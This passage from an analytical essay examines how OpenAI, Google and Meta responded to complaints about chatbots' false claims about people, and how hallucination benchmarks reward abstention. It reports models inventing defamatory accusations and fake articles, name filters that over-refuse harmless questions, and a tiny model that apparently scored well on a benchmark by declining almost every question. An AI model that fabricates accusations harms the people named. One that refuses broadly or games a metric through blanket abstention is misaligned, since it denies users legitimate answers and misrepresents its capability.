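Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who would not discuss individual cases but said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people "to protect their privacy". The company said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. Privacy best explains the block on Scorza's name, since Techdirt believes he asked OpenAI to delete his data and got a block instead. It fits Zittrain less well, because he says he never asked for a block. The privacy and false-claims explanations also overlap, because Europeans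 can use privacy law to complain about false information.

Neither explanation accounts for Walters. If OpenAI had blocked everyone who might win damages, his name should have been among the first. Walters never asked for a retraction, whereas Hood demanded a correction by a deadline. OpenAI may therefore have responded to demands more than to lawsuits, though this is only a guess based on few cases.

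OpenAI unblocked Mayer's name within about a week of the Reddit post. Turley's name stayed blocked much longer and may still be blocked. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, found in April 2025 that ChatGPT still would not answer questions about him. At about the same time, Rall reported in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* that his own name was blocked too and that OpenAI had not answered his emails. There seems to be no later public test, so nobody outside the company can say which filters remain.

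These filters are the clearest example of topic-level refusal on record. ChatGPT could surely have named Turley's employer, but the filter blocked that along with the harassment story. However, the filters covered only a handful of people in a product with hundreds of millions of users. This is much closer to answering questions about everyone except those who object than to a general refusal to discuss people.

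### Google removes Gemma from a website

At a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, questioned a Google executive about Gemma, a family of models that Google lets developers download. Gemma had produced a story that Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape and that Blackburn had defended him. The executive replied that hallucinations were a known issue and that Google was working hard to reduce them.

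The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about a second falsehood. When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma had generated an account of accusations by a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the state senate, with links to invented news articles. Her campaign was in 1998, and nobody had made such an accusation. She asked what filters Google had and why they had failed, and told the company to shut the model down until it could control it.

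By 1 November, Google was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* reports Google's explanation that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there. Google said it had never intended this use and wanted to "prevent this confusion". Developers could still use Gemma through the API.

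The withdrawal did not make the model more accurate. Senator Marsha Blackburn complains in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), from her office, that developers had already built Gemma into hundreds of other products. She also reports that Gemini, Google's consumer chatbot, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and takes this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the error. Castro agrees in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI* that the accusation was false but stresses that Gemma and Gemini are different sets of models.

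Blackburn's statement doesn't include Gemini's reply. Gemini may have correctly answered no, said it didn't know, or declined to discuss accusations against politicians. Asking it about a politician who has faced such an accusation would help distinguish these possibilities.

Political pressure and publicity are the obvious explanations for Google's decision, which came within three days of a Senate hearing. Legal risk may also have contributed, since Blackburn's letter gave Google notice of a specific false output and Starbuck had sued the company that same month. These pressures came almost at once, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

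Google kept Gemma on its API, just as OpenAI had left its API unfiltered, even though a false accusation shown to a developer is still a publication. Both companies may have been more worried about falsehoods that ordinary users would see and share than about every reply that could support a lawsuit. They may also have expected developers to add their own safeguards.

### Meta hires the man who sued it

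Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot repeatedly and falsely described him as a participant in the Capitol riot. They settled in August. Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that the settlement gave him a role advising the company on bias in its AI.

Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* quotes a joint statement in which Meta and Starbuck said that Meta had made "tremendous strides" in its chatbot's accuracy since it began discussing these issues with him. They also promised to work together to reduce political bias and hallucinations.

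Of these cases, this one comes closest to a complaint that led to a general improvement in accuracy. But the statement included no error rates, and both sides had an interest in presenting the settlement as a success. Meta would probably have improved its chatbot over those months anyway. An adviser on political bias is an odd remedy for a false claim about a crime, which suggests that Meta was at least partly trying to repair its relations with conservatives.

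Google similarly told the Munich court that a revision had removed the false summaries. In both cases, the company may well have improved its model, but outsiders could not check how much, or whether the improvement helped anyone other than the claimant.

### A corrected summary and a repeated one

Ashley MacIsaac, the Canadian fiddler whom a Google AI Overview wrongly described as a sex offender, has sued the company for $1.5 million. Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), which carries a *National Post* report, describes how the summary stopped appearing after the error became public in December 2025. By May 2026, AI Overviews for MacIsaac's name mentioned the earlier mistake. A search for sexual offences by a Newfoundland man with the same surname produced a warning about the mistake.

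This is much better than a name filter because people can still look up MacIsaac and read about the mix-up in the summary. Google said at the time that it uses such examples to improve its systems, and Tech Newsday's *Canadian musician sues Google after AI Overview falsely identified him* quotes a spokesperson on the company's investment in quality.

Publicity may account for most of the change, though. AI Overviews draw on web pages, and by May many pages described the error. If a private individual's case never reached the news, Google's software would have no such pages to find. MacIsaac also alleges that Google never offered him an apology or a retraction.

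James Keene's complaint suggests that publicity isn't always enough. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatized his story. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence without parole, citing a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim. A later version described him as serving life for murdering three women. When asked about his net worth, Google's software replied that the name belonged to a criminal, not a celebrity.

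Keene says he told Google that the claims were false. His case reached federal court in September 2025. He alleges that in June 2026 an AI Overview still described him as serving life without parole, and now placed him in a specific prison town in North Carolina. His amended complaint, filed in October 2026, alleges that the latest false statements appeared in late September, the month a judge let part of the case go ahead. Google had not yet answered the amended complaint, and Keene has not proved his allegations.

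If Keene's account is accurate, Google neither blocked his name nor reliably corrected the falsehood. His central complaint is about one recurring claim, unlike the varied accusations in Starbuck's lawsuit, so a table like the one Volokh proposes should have caught most versions of the claim.

*Black Bird* is about Keene's attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison, so the software may have attributed that man's sentence to Keene. If so, the error resembles the ones about Hood and Lemley.

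### Changes that nobody can see

These cases are probably not typical. People noticed the name filters because they produced a conspicuous error message. If OpenAI had trained its model to reply "I don't have reliable information about him", hardly anyone would have suspected a connection to a complaint. Companies may have retrained their models after other complaints without telling anyone. Google says it uses errors to improve its systems, which implies that something like this happens, but not how often or how well it works.

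The known complainants include a senator, two law professors, a mayor and several people with an audience. A company that fears bad publicity has more reason to respond to them than to unknown people, whose complaints it may handle quite differently.

There is also no comparison group. To measure the effect of complaints, researchers would need people about whom the same model had made similarly serious false claims, only some of whom had complained. They would also have to ask the model the same questions before and after each complaint, because models change and some falsehoods disappear without anyone objecting. The closest comparison in the public record is between Hood, who got a filter after threatening to sue, and Walters, who sued but didn't get one.

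### Are models abstaining more in general?

The best score on *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that penalizes errors, was 4.8 at its launch in November 2025. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' revision from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but the revision can't be the reason for the improvement, because it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

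A model can score higher by answering more questions correctly or by guessing less. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including abstentions and partial answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, and Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy is 68%. Together with the net scores, these figures are enough to calculate how often each model was right, wrong or neither. The last three rows apply heavier penalties to the same answers.

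| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 4.6 | 22 |
| Abstained or partly right | 37 | 10 |
| Net score, penalty 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Net score, penalty 3 | 45 | 2 |
| Net score, penalty 9 | 18 | −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it was wrong nearly five times as often. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.1 would have scored far below a model that answered nothing, while Gemini 4 Carbon would have scored above it. Both are among the top three models, yet they treat questions they can't answer very differently, so the best models have not all become cautious.

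A low hallucination rate is not impressive by itself. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%, but its net score can be no higher than 46 because it is not in the top three. It therefore answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly and failed to give a full answer to about half or more. In an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B ranked first on this measure with a rate of 1%. It very probably achieved that rate by declining to answer almost every question.

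### Lawsuits or leaderboards?

Google is the defendant in most of the recent disputes over false AI statements, and its models now have the lowest hallucination rates on this benchmark. Someone who believes liability teaches models to abstain could reasonably cite this as evidence.

The rest of the evidence fits that explanation poorly. When the benchmark launched, the models with the lowest hallucination rates came from Anthropic, which is not a defendant in any of the defamation disputes described here (Artificial Analysis, 2025). OpenAI's and xAI's models did well mainly because they answered more questions correctly. The benchmark's questions cover law, health, business, software, science and the humanities, whereas a company worried about defamation would start with claims about people.

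The timing of OpenAI's releases also counts against the liability explanation. In April 2025, while still defending itself in *Walters*, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which made false claims about people at two to three times the rate of their predecessor, o1. It won the case in May and a few months later released the GPT-5 models, which abstained far more and made far fewer errors. Models take a long time to develop, so the dates are not conclusive, but a company responding mainly to the lawsuit is unlikely to have released them in this order.

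Evaluation gives developers a more direct reason to penalize guessing. Developers and customers compare models using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. According to Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total in the latest version, and avoiding hallucinations for 5%.

Although accuracy has twice the weight, the index doesn't favor guessing, at least for a model that already makes few errors. If the second component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would raise its score by answering another question only if its answer were more than about 58% likely to be right. The two components together give Gemini 4 Carbon about 10.3 points and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4. A mainstream scoreboard now penalizes guessing, which is roughly what Kalai and colleagues wanted.

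That doesn't prove the index caused the improvement. Developers had other reasons to reduce errors, such as having customers in law and medicine, and they may have begun before the benchmark existed. The models don't seem to have simply memorized the published questions, because 86 models scored almost the same on those as on the ones Artificial Analysis keeps private.

These scores also don't show whether models have become more careful about people, since a model could get better at declining obscure questions about tax law while making as many false accusations as before. PersonQA could have shown this, but the hallucination sections of OpenAI's latest system cards no longer use it.

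### What declining costs a developer

Caution still lowers a model's rank on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon is nine points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on accuracy. If it had guessed on the 37 questions it left unanswered or only partly answered, and a quarter of the guesses had been right, it would have matched Claude's accuracy. Its net score would have fallen from 54 to about 36, but the accuracy figures would not have shown that drop.

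Most of the Intelligence Index also gives no obvious reward for abstaining, because it consists of coding, scientific and office tasks that a model has to complete. Some newer tests penalize fabrication in such work. One, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A model therefore gains nothing by inventing a case, but it may also get no credit for a document stating that it couldn't find one.

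The evidence about customers is thinner. Raters' preference for confident answers and predictions that users will abandon a cautious chatbot don't show how much money a company loses. The deduction for needless refusals in *UtilityBench* doesn't show this either, because the researchers chose its size.

People notice when a model refuses to discuss them, a drawback that these tests don't measure. Turley complained that ChatGPT had first defamed him and then deleted him. Rall compared his treatment to Stalin's erasure of dissidents from photographs. MRC Free Speech America pointed out that ChatGPT readily answered questions about Nina Jankowicz, a former Biden administration official who had often clashed with Turley, and accused it of taking sides. Blackburn had accused Google of political bias because its model invented a story about her, so a company can face that accusation whether its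 model defames a conservative or refuses to mention one.

A block can also affect people who have nothing to do with the complaint. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list if one of the students was called David Mayer. Perhaps that is why OpenAI unblocked such a common name so quickly, although it says the name should never have been blocked.

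Omitting a person creates little legal risk. Turley notes that American law has no established precedent for a right to be mentioned, and he doubts that executives will hurry to fix omissions they aren't liable for.

Leaving a business out of a search summary may carry even less risk for the search company. Manic (2026) predicts in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* that the Munich ruling will make AI search tools more cautious, and that they will stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. No one has measured this effect. If the prediction is right, those businesses may never find out, because a customer who asks for a local roofer will see other roofers' names and no error message.
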